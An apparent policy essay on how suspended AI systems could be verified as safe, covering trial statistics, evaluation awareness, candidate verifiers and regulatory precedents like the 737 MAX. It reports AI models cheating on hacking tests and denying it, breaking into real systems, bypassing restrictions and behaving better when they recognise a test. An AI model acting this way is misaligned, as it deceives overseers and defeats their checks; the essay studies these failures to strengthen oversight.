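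The absence of suspicious reasoning is weak evidence that a model is aligned. AISI tested five leading models for cheating on hacking exercises and published the results in July. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Mythos Preview, the best of the five, tried in 7.8%, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). Neither questioning the models nor reading their reasoning revealed all of the cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked. AISI counted the attempts with an AI monitor, which may have missed some, so it treats the totals as lower bounds.

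A model's reasoning can also become too convoluted to interpret. By the end of training meant to improve a model's abilities, OpenAI sometimes had difficulty telling even whether the model thought it was in an alignment test.

### Records from real work

Developers also keep records of their models' actions. After Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during misconfigured hacking tests, it searched its records for other cases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a group of transcripts containing a fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal activity, using a simple filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four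 incidents and nothing else as severe.

That is reassuring about a very large number of transcripts, provided Claude judges related models accurately. The first search is a reason for caution, because it looked thorough until Anthropic found the files it had left out.

Anthropic also monitors its staff's use of its models, and reports that Claude Opus 5 tried to bypass restrictions or gain illegitimate access in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In these cases, the model was trying to complete a user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

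Customer complaints are the weakest of these records, but they cover uses that testers wouldn't think of. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents and classes 121 of them as severe. Testers can't calculate a failure rate from these reports, because nobody has verified them or knows how many uses went well, but they can use the reports to decide what to test next.

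### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose System B fails in a fraction p of its uses. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this chance drops to 5% when p times n is about 3. If a tester sees no failures in n trials, the true failure rate is therefore probably below about 3/n, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing none would have been less than 5%. Statisticians call 3/n an upper bound with 95% confidence.

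A system that people use a billion times a day can fail often even when the bound is tiny:

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below about | Daily failures at that rate, with a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, and most failures may be harmless. But officials considering System B are worried about a disaster. On the invented figures used earlier, suspension was worthwhile if the chance of a disaster was above 1 in 5,000 a day. If System B does a million tasks a day, that threshold is 1 in 5 billion per task. Showing by trials alone that the risk is lower would take 15 billion trials without a disaster, which is 41 years of System B's ordinary work.

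Nobody will run that test, so testers have to rely on indirect evidence. They can count smaller failures that would probably come before a disaster, such as a single weakened control, and they can focus on situations where failure seems most likely. If System B behaves well in 30,000 situations that are much more tempting than its normal work, its failure rate in normal work is probably well under 1 in 10,000, though testers would have to judge how far under because they can't calculate it from the results.

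The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use in every way that affects the result. A hospital would learn very little from thirty million test requests about accounting software. Testers also cannot sample the requests that customers will invent next year.

### How much a pass should change anyone's mind

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 models, 500, or 5%, are misaligned. Aligned models pass a certain test 95% of the time, and misaligned models pass it 60% of the time. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

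After one test, 9,025 aligned models and 300 misaligned ones have passed, so a model that passed has about a 3.2% chance (300 in 9,325) of being misaligned. The test helps only a little because misaligned models pass it so often.

More tests help a great deal if the results are independent, meaning that a misaligned model that passed one test is no more likely to pass the next. The chance that it passes all ten is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. About 3 of the 500 misaligned models would pass all ten, along with about 5,690 aligned ones, so a model with ten passes would have about a 0.05% chance of being misaligned.

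But about 40% of the aligned models, the other 3,810 or so, would fail at least once. A government that required ten straight passes would keep many harmless systems off the market. It could let developers retest models that fail, but then they could also retest a misaligned model until it passed.

A failed test is ambiguous too. On the first test, 475 aligned models and 200 misaligned ones fail, so a model that fails has only about a 30% chance of being misaligned. Investigators should find out why a model failed before they treat the failure as proof of misalignment. AISI could investigate Mythos 5 this way because it had the full transcripts and could rerun the exercise.

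### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness makes the independence assumption doubtful, because a model that recognises one test may well recognise the next. Suppose 60% of misaligned models recognise all ten tests and pass by behaving well, while the other 40% recognise none and fail. A single test gives the same result as before. But the 300 misaligned models that pass the first test also pass the other nine, while chance failures reduce the number of aligned models that pass all ten to about 5,690. A model with ten passes then has a 5% chance of being misaligned, the same as before testing.

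The truth may lie between these extremes. In the middle row below, a tenth of misaligned models recognise every test, and the rest pass often enough to keep the overall pass rate at 60%.

| Misaligned models that recognise every test | Chance that a model with ten passes is misaligned |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05% |
| One in ten | 0.9% |
| Six in ten, and no others pass | 5% |

Even in the middle case, ten passes leave about 17 times as much doubt as they would if the results were independent. Another hundred tests of the same kind would hardly reduce that doubt.

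Anthropic's recent models often seem to notice when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the figures in the November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the signs of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the signs were linked to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

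As cheema complains, Anthropic did not report how much the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction. An official needs that information more than the 43% figure, which does not mean that the model hid bad behaviour in 43% of its tests.

A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of the same model, a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but any verifier could repeat it on a larger scale with little effort. On Gray Swan's test, Fable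 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, according to InternetUA (2026). A verifier who had only that figure might be far too optimistic about some tasks.

Believing it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 seems to have attacked real people partly because it decided they were part of an exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. This is sensible because a model that wrongly thinks it is in a simulation could make the same mistake while working for a customer. A developer shouldn't be able to dismiss every bad result by saying the model knew it was only a test.

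Researchers disagree about how much it matters that models can recognize tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a study of six models with published weights, concludes that nobody can ignore the problem or reduce it to a single number. It cites one work whose title reports a "limited effect on behaviour" and another whose title says awareness "inflates measured safety". According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both saw newer models behave better than Mythos 5 had, but they disagree about whether better training or better recognition of tests explains the improvement. If the developer and a government institute can't settle this after both studying the model closely, an official reading their reports won't be able to either.

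### Are the tests already good enough?

Some people argue, reasonably, that existing tests justify practical confidence in leading models. To look safe, a badly misaligned model would have to go undetected in behavioural tests, internal analysis and the monitoring of real work all at once. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four serious incidents, all in hacking tests where Claude had been told that it was in a simulation. The company's monitoring of daily use found mostly overeager attempts to finish a job. After reading the system card for Mythos 5.2, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the model's misalignment risk was low (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). People also rely on doctors and pilots without proof of what they want.

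Sceptics can reply that these methods share some weaknesses, since a model that recognises tests might also recognise monitoring, and much of the evidence comes from the companies that sell the models. Mowshowitz agrees with the rating but calls such judgements "a function of vibes", because developers gather a lot of data and then decide whether it feels like enough. The August change in Anthropic's own risk rating also shows the limits of its audits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to the hacking incidents, real break-ins that revealed something the audits had not.

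A model that behaves better can still pose more risk. *Section 4a*, from the same reader's notes, quotes Anthropic as calling Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far and also probably its greatest alignment-related risk. The model misbehaved less often but could do more damage when it did.

The optimists are probably right about common, modest failures, which testers can count and engineers can reduce. Their evidence is much weaker for the rare, severe failures that would justify suspending System B. It is good enough for deciding whether to let a model write a report, but not for guaranteeing that the model will never sabotage a power station.

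### What a verifier could sign today

After a few months of good work on the repaired System B, with full access, a verifier could honestly sign a statement like this one:

- In 30,000 trials on requests that the developer had not seen, with the tools customers use, System B weakened no shutdown control. If those trials resemble real use, it does so in fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests.
- Telling System B that it was being tested made no measurable difference to its behaviour, and neither did running it in teams.
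- Auditors who had found planted goals in 15 of 20 other models searched System B's weights, training records and reasoning, and found no hidden goal.
- A search of all the code that System B had written for customers who shared their records found no kind of sabotage that reviewers had not already reported.

Those findings would give officials good reason to let System B return to customers who check its work. Each comes from a stated method that a second team could repeat.

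No verifier could honestly certify that System B has no hidden goals, that it is aligned in general, or that the chance of a disaster is below 1 in 5,000 a day. A verifier's expert opinion on these points is useful, but more trials of the same kind won't turn it into a measurement.

Showing that a system is misaligned is much easier than showing that it is aligned. A few transcripts, a repeatable experiment and a check for innocent explanations may be enough, as they were for Mythos 5. A government can therefore gather the evidence to suspend a system much faster than a developer can gather the evidence to have the suspension lifted.

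## Who could do the verifying

A statement clearing System B is credible only if the people who sign it could have found a fault and had no strong reason to overlook or exaggerate one. They need skill, access to the weights and training records, and enough staff and computing power. They also need to be independent of both the developer and the government that issued the order. No existing organisation meets all these requirements.

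| Verifier | Skill | Access | Staff and computing power | Independence from the developer | Independence from the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | High | Complete | Ample | None | High |
| A government institute | High in Britain, doubtful in the US | Voluntary in Britain and the US, by law in the EU | Very small in the US | Good | Poor, unless another country issued the order |
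| An independent evaluator | High | Whatever the developer allows | Small teams | Partial | Good |
| A licensed private body | Unproven | By law | Unproven | Poor if the developer hires it | Partial, since it needs a licence |

### The developer

System B's developer could start work the same afternoon because it already has the weights, the logs and the engineers who trained the model. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts for break-ins because the transcripts were on its own computers, and no outsider could have done that quickly.

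But the developer loses money every day that System B is off, so it will be tempted to interpret unclear evidence in its own favor. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had a public version and a private one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that its research had sped up considerably thanks to AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Neither version was false, but the public one was more reassuring. A developer could likewise make its findings about System B sound more reassuring without lying, so it should supply the evidence and let someone else judge it.

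### Government institutes

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, relies on developers' cooperation. On 2 June 2026, ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that set up a framework for releasing the most advanced models. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary. Participating developers give the government access to a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. A rejected May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

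Early access would let officials learn about System B before anything went wrong. But the access is voluntary, so a developer with something to hide can refuse it. This is much less of a problem after a suspension, because a developer that wants its product back is unlikely to turn away testers who could clear it.

CAISI may not have the capacity to use the access it gets. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, and the head of its parent agency, NIST, took over temporarily. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) called CAISI a "tiny" division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for this work until 2029. The version introduced in July authorises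 no such sum, doesn't mention CAISI, and gives most of the work to a new Under Secretary, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. Anthropic has offered government testers a large amount of computing power, which would help, but CAISI would then depend on a company it was supposed to check.

CAISI also belongs to the department that issued the June order. Its researchers' reported praise for Fable 5's original safeguards suggests they were willing to embarrass their own Secretary. But the public learned of the praise from Anthropic, and a verifier isn't much of a check on anyone if its findings reach the public only through the company it tested.

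CAISI has since moved closer to the White House. By October it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan for three of its senior officials to work under the President's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House connection was raising concerns about the centre's independence. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result, but a developer that had quarrelled with the President would have good reason to want another body to test its system as well.

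Britain's AISI showed with its investigation of Mythos 5 that a government institute can be very good at verification. AISI could be a credible check on an American suspension order, because it doesn't work for the American government. If a British minister suspended System B, AISI would be checking its own government's order, as CAISI would be with an American one.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal power to evaluate general-purpose models. It can appoint outside experts to do so, including members of a scientific panel who must be independent of AI developers. This partly separates the people who test a model from the officials who may restrict it. The Office may still be short of expertise, since METR says it gives the Office technical assistance.

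### Independent evaluators

METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is probably the best guide to what an outside evaluator can do. METR studied how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speedup was due to AI. Checking whether a model is aligned is a different task, but it requires similar access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it could use Anthropic's models for free.

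METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the METR team concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Readers can't check this very well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR admitted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

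Redactions aren't always this heavy. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

Redactions would also do less damage in a suspension, because the official who decides whether to lift the order can read the full report in private. But System B's customers and competitors would have to trust the official. If they already suspect a political deal, a heavily redacted report won't persuade them otherwise.

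In October, Anthropic went further and gave a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees got company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), while Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement, meaning that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The METR team arguably does depend on Anthropic operationally, because it uses the company's equipment and workspace.

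SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check on the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would usually be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR.

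Anthropic's power to end the arrangement is a serious weakness in a voluntary scheme. It would matter less for System B, because a government could make full access a condition of redeployment. The social ties are a conflict of interest, but METR's published work doesn't look lenient. In May, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had used to support its case on automated research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

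Few people can test a leading model properly, and many of them have worked together. A rule that excluded everyone with a friend at an AI company might exclude most of those who could find System B's fault. A more sensible rule would exclude people with financial interests or close personal relationships, and have the others disclose their ties.

Thieves also target evaluators. METR (2026) described two security incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, they tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. But a copy of System B's weights would be far more valuable than a stolen key, so evaluators should probably work on the developer's premises, even if that makes them less independent.

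### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

Section 5 of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act would give private verifiers a legal right to the access that METR must negotiate. The new Under Secretary would license these verifiers, called independent verification organizations (IVOs). A developer would need an IVO if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI.

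The developer would choose and hire its own IVO, and presumably pay it, though Section 5 doesn't specify who pays. The bill forbids payment that depends on results for the auditor who checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework, but strangely not for IVOs. It leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest largely to regulations, which would have to include reporting on where their money comes from. The Under Secretary could license only applicants who had shown they were independent of the AI industry. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Trahan's office adds that the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, would report every year on whether IVOs were staying independent.

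An IVO could see unredacted records and talk to the developer's staff, and it could examine the developer's systems as far as the work reasonably required. The developer could impose narrow security rules, but the IVO would have to report any important limit on what it saw. It would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer couldn't soften the findings before the government saw them.

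These routine reports would cover the developer's safety arrangements as a whole, including its internal use of models, but wouldn't certify individual products. For System B, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to check whether a repair had worked.

If an IVO concluded that System B posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could then consider an emergency order. Because the 72 hours start only when the IVO reaches that conclusion, an IVO that didn't want to upset its client could avoid making a referral by continuing to study the problem.

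The bill would also protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. A victim could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. If System B destroyed $2 billion of property without hurting anyone, the property owners couldn't recover anything from an IVO that had barely examined the system.

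A decent argument for some protection from liability is that one disaster could bankrupt any verifier, so competent people might refuse the work or never approve a model. But near-total immunity removes an important reason to be careful, and leaves the bill relying mainly on the threat of losing the licence. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. That exception gives it a reason to list every defect it can think of. Limited liability for gross negligence would be a better compromise, because it would punish carelessness without making every mistake ruinous.

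### Who pays the verifier, and who is its boss?

A verifier paid by System B's developer may be lenient because it will want the developer to hire it again. A verifier that answers to the official who suspended System B may be harsh, because passing the system quickly would make that official look foolish. But once a minister has made a deal with the developer, a verifier that answers to the minister may feel that it should find System B safe.

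Random assignment is the best answer to the first problem. Officials could draw System B's verifier by lot from an approved list and pay it from a fund to which all large developers contribute. The verifier would then lose nothing by giving a harsh verdict. This works less well if the list has only three names, since each verifier will expect to assess the same developer again. A lottery also doesn't protect the developer if the minister who orders the suspension controls the list, so a separate body should keep it.

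Using several verifiers helps if they work differently. In the earlier example, a clean audit by a team that finds three-quarters of planted goals lowered the chance that System B had a hidden goal from 5% to about 1.3%. A clean audit by a second, equally good team would lower it to about 0.3%, provided the two teams' mistakes were unrelated. If both teams run the same tests and miss the same goals, the chance stays at 1.3% and the second audit is mostly a waste of money. Officials could, for example, hire both METR and Apollo Research and have each plan its work separately.

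Publishing the methods and evidence lets other people catch a verifier who is too friendly or too hostile. Cotra (2026) makes this argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written after working on METR's Hugging Face investigation. Cotra thinks it is too early to talk of verification, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Evaluators should therefore investigate and publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views. This is good advice, though the exact test questions should stay secret until the test is over.

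An appeal can correct a bad finding, as long as the person who hears it didn't issue the order. But it comes late, and a judge who knows little about AI will tend to defer to the verifier. Choosing the verifier well is therefore more important than providing an appeal.

### Finding the facts and accepting the risk

A verifier can report that System B probably weakens a control in fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests. An elected government, or an official who answers to one, should decide whether that is safe enough for a hospital, because that is a political question.

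The FRONTIER Act would have an IVO both estimate a model's expected benefits and catastrophic risk and weigh one against the other. The Secretary would still make the final decision on an emergency order, but could avoid responsibility for it by pointing to the IVO's verdict. It would be better for the IVO to estimate the benefits and risks separately and leave the weighing to the Secretary.

The two jobs can't be fully separated, because testers also make value judgements, such as what counts as weakening a control and how many trials are enough. Officials and testers should settle these questions before the tests begin, when nobody knows which answer will favour the developer. METR's November review shows why this matters. METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk was low but disagreed about whether the models had crossed a warning threshold that Anthropic itself had set.

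### When verifiers disagree

Two teams' results can seem to conflict when they differ only by chance. Suppose one team sees System B weaken a control 3 times in 30,000 trials, and another sees no failures in 30,000. Together they have 3 failures in 60,000, or 1 in 20,000. At that rate, a team would see no failures in 30,000 trials about 22% of the time, so both results could easily be right. If the first team had seen 300 failures, chance couldn't explain the difference, and the teams should swap test questions and software to find out what they did differently.

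If a second team can reproduce a serious failure, officials should believe it even if many other teams found nothing. Deciding by majority vote would be a mistake, because several weak searches can all miss a failure that a good one finds.

Requiring every verifier to pass System B would be too strict, for the same reason as requiring ten straight passes. If each of five verifiers wrongly fails a harmless system 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, nearly a quarter of harmless systems would stay suspended. So if nobody else can reproduce a failure, even with help from the team that reported it, that failure should count for little.

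The hardest disputes are about what the results mean. Anthropic and AISI both saw newer models behave better than Mythos 5 but couldn't agree on why. More trials may not settle such a dispute, so the order should specify in advance which side bears the burden of proof. Otherwise, officials will be free to pick the expert they like. They could also let System B return for the uses that every verifier considers safe while the dispute about the others continues.

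### Would other governments have to accept the finding?

Other governments don't have to accept an American finding that System B is safe unless a treaty or their own law requires them to, and sometimes they shouldn't accept it. They may tolerate less risk, or their hospitals may use System B in ways that the American tests didn't cover. They may also suspect that the US government cleared it to help an American company.

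They will often lack the evidence to judge. Under the FRONTIER Act, the public would get a redacted version of an IVO's report, and the full version would be exempt from freedom of information requests. A British official who could read only the public version would have little reason to rely on it.

Sharing test results would make more sense for governments than accepting one another's verdicts. If American testers ran 30,000 trials properly, AISI could check the records and a sample of the trials instead of repeating them all. Britain could then apply its own standard to the same results. Sharing would also help the government that ordered the suspension. A US official who ignored AISI's findings on Mythos 5 because they came from London would have missed the most important evidence about the model's alignment.

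## How long verification can reasonably take

The verifier cannot say on the first day when System B will return to service, because nobody yet knows what is wrong with it. But officials can usually estimate how long the next step will take. First, the verifier gets access to the system, reproduces the problem and looks for its cause. Then the developer repairs the fault, the verifier tests the repair, and an official decides whether it is good enough.

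### How long each step has taken

Evaluators of AI systems rarely publish how long each part of their work took, but some cases from 2025 and 2026 give a rough idea:

| Step | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Access | CAISI's tests of Fable 5's safeguards during the suspension | Less than three weeks, including the tests |
| Reproducing the problem | One person's experiment on whether Fable 5.2 cheats less when told it is being tested | A couple of days |
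| Finding the cause | METR's study of why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Less than two months from the attack to publication |
| Repair | OpenAI's return to an older version of GPT-4o in 2025 | A few days |
| Repair | Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 | Less than three weeks |
| Retesting | METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, which needed similar access | Eleven weeks |
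| Decision | Lutnick's move from a partial to a full release | Four days |

If System B's verifier already had access and each later step took the longest time shown here, the work would last about five and a half months. This estimate is rough because METR's eleven-week study involved only a small team and didn't test a repair. Investigators might also never find the cause.

System C, the chatbot with the leaky filter, should need far less time. All the steps for Fable 5 were finished within 18 days, partly because Amazon had already reproduced the problem.

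### What more staff or AI could speed up

Retesting is the easiest step to shorten, because many trials can run at once. Suppose one trial of System B takes 20 minutes. A single copy would need more than a year to complete 30,000 trials, but 500 copies would finish in 20 hours. If the 300 strangest results each need half an hour of human review, the review would take 150 hours, which is nearly four weeks of work for one reader or two days for ten.

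AI can do much of the first reading, as Claude did in Anthropic's search for break-ins. But an AI reviewer that resembles System B may overlook the same things System B does, so the verifier should use more than one company's model and have people check a sample of what those models passed.

Extra staff help less with finding the cause, because they can test several explanations at once only if someone has thought of them. More computing power can shorten a repair that involves retraining, though engineers may have to retrain the system several times before the repair works.

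Some evidence takes time to gather, no matter how many people work on it. If System A's fault depends on winter demand, engineers can simulate a cold night in July, but they must wait until winter to observe the real grid under those conditions. Similarly, METR's conclusions about Claude Opus 4.6 rested partly on weeks of public use, which a larger team couldn't have shortened.

Regulators of cars, aircraft and nuclear reactors have much more experience of keeping a product out of use until someone shows it is safe. Three of their cases illustrate what takes up the time.

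### Cruise gave up before its permits returned

On 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco suffered serious injuries in a collision with a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits because of safety concerns and because the company had not disclosed everything about the collision, KQED reported.

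The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says, "There is no set time for a suspension." The DMV had told Cruise how to apply for reinstatement, but the statement didn't list the steps. The DMV would approve an application only after Cruise had met the requirements "to the department's satisfaction". Cruise could keep testing its cars with a safety driver, so its engineers could continue work that might help it regain the permits.

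The cause of the injuries was fairly clear. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change software that had made the taxi pull over, dragging the pedestrian, when it should have stayed where it was. Engineers can stage a similar collision with a dummy and see whether the car stops. But the DMV had also found that Cruise misrepresented safety information, and such a test can't show that the company will be honest in the future.

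Cruise's verification was never finished. In December 2024, nearly 14 months into the suspension, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. Cruise had still not regained its driverless permits in California.

It is hard to say how much of this the suspension caused. According to The Robot Report, GM lost $732 million on Cruise in the third quarter of 2023, before the suspension began, even as its chief executive predicted that Cruise could earn $50 billion a year by 2030. GM would not have waited indefinitely while losing $8 million a day, though a more patient owner might have kept going.

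### The 737 MAX took twenty months

The FAA grounded Boeing's 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second of two crashes that together killed 346 people. The day before, it had said its review gave no basis for grounding the aircraft, but evidence from the wreckage and satellite tracking then suggested that the crashes were similar.

The order, published as the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), referred only to the "possibility of a shared cause". It had no end date. The FAA would lift the ban when it was no longer necessary to address an emergency, which is a very general condition. The order still allowed flights for testing and repairs.

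Investigators traced both crashes to the same weakness. When a single sensor gave a false reading of the angle at which the wings meet the air, software called MCAS pushed the nose down. It could do so again each time the pilots corrected it.

In April 2019, the FAA expected Boeing's final software within weeks, according to updates collected by FAA (2021). Boeing did not submit its final design documents until October 2020, partly because investigators kept finding new problems. The FAA announced another potential risk in June 2019, and its review with Boeing uncovered a very rare computer failure that pilots would have had to correct quickly. Boeing redesigned the software so that the aircraft's two flight computers would check each other.

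The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) shows that flying took up little of the review. Engineers finished a first round of failure tests in November 2019 and the last in August 2020. The certification flights took three days. After receiving the final documents, the FAA took another 32 days to approve the design.

More inspectors might not have shortened the review much. FAA (2020) reports that over 40 staff spent more than 60,000 hours on it across more than 22 months, a period that presumably includes work on the software before the grounding. Forty people working full-time could do that much work in about nine months, so the FAA probably spent much of the remaining time waiting for Boeing to revise its designs and resubmit them.

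The eventual conditions for returning to service were precise enough for an airline to know when it had met them. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required new flight-control and display software, wiring changes, a sensor test and a trial flight for each grounded aircraft. Airlines also had to adopt new crew procedures, and their pilots needed simulator training. But the FAA did not publish these conditions for comment until August 2020, almost 17 months after the grounding.

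Part of the problem was that Boeing had been checking its own work. The FAA lets some manufacturers' employees carry out certification tasks on its behalf. An audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The arrangement also didn't ensure that the Boeing employees were independent enough.

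During the grounding, the FAA itself made every finding and approval on the MCAS changes. It also asked experts who had not worked on the original certification to review Boeing's repairs. This probably took longer than letting Boeing approve its own repairs, but few people would have trusted Boeing's approval by then.

The FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue the certificate that each new MAX needs before it can fly. AVweb's *FAA Takes Over All New MAX Airworthiness Certifications* reported that the agency would do that job itself until Boeing had "fully functional quality control and verification processes in place". Boeing got part of the job back only in September 2025, almost five years after the MAX returned to service. For some months Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA found that the results were comparable, then returned the whole job to Boeing in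 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

The FAA let the MAX fly again while it still doubted Boeing, because its own inspectors checked every new aircraft. This was a sensible way to separate trust in a product from trust in its maker. A government could do the same for System B by having outsiders test each update until the developer has earned back the right to test its own.

Boeing put its direct costs at $20.7 billion, including $8.6 billion in compensation for airlines, according to Hartford Business Journal's *Boeing's 737 Max debacle could be the most expensive corporate blunder ever*. That is about $34 million for each of the 616 days of the grounding. The total leaves out most of what Boeing would owe the victims' families, but those payments resulted from the crashes rather than the delay.

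### Japan had to write the test first

In March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and a tsunami flooded its backup supply. Several reactors lost cooling and melted down. Japan's other reactors kept running until their scheduled inspections and then stayed off. By May 2012 all of them had stopped, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, the regulator that Japan created after the accident. The government later allowed two reactors at the Ohi plant to run until September 2013.

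People soon understood what had happened at Fukushima. Most of Japan's other reactors had no known fault, but the old rules hardly covered severe accidents, so meeting them was little evidence of safety. The regulator wrote new rules in less than ten months, and they took effect in July 2013.

The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Enforcement of the New Regulatory Requirements for Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* (2013) describes new rules that required plants to prepare for a tsunami larger than any on record, with defences such as sea walls and watertight doors. The required battery life rose from 30 minutes to 24 hours. Operators also had to survey volcanoes within 160 kilometres and plan for a deliberate aircraft crash. The regulator gave existing plants five extra years to complete some measures, so a reactor could restart before it had every improvement.

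*Japan Formally OKs New Nuclear Safety Requirements* (Claims Journal, June 2013) reported that inspections would probably take several months and that plants could reopen by early 2014. The first reactor to restart under the new rules was Sendai 1, in August 2015, 25 months after the rules took effect and more than four years after the Fukushima accident.

Most of Japan's remaining reactors are still off. World Nuclear Association's *Japan* counts 15 that had restarted by July 2026 and 18 operable reactors that still needed permission to restart, eight of which had not applied. JAIF, a Japanese nuclear industry association, puts the combined capacity of the 15 at 14.6 gigawatts.

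Some delays came after the technical work ended. Japan consults the host town and prefecture after the regulator approves a restart. The US Energy Information Administration listed three reactors that were approved but still off in December 2024. One of them, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, restarted in February 2026.

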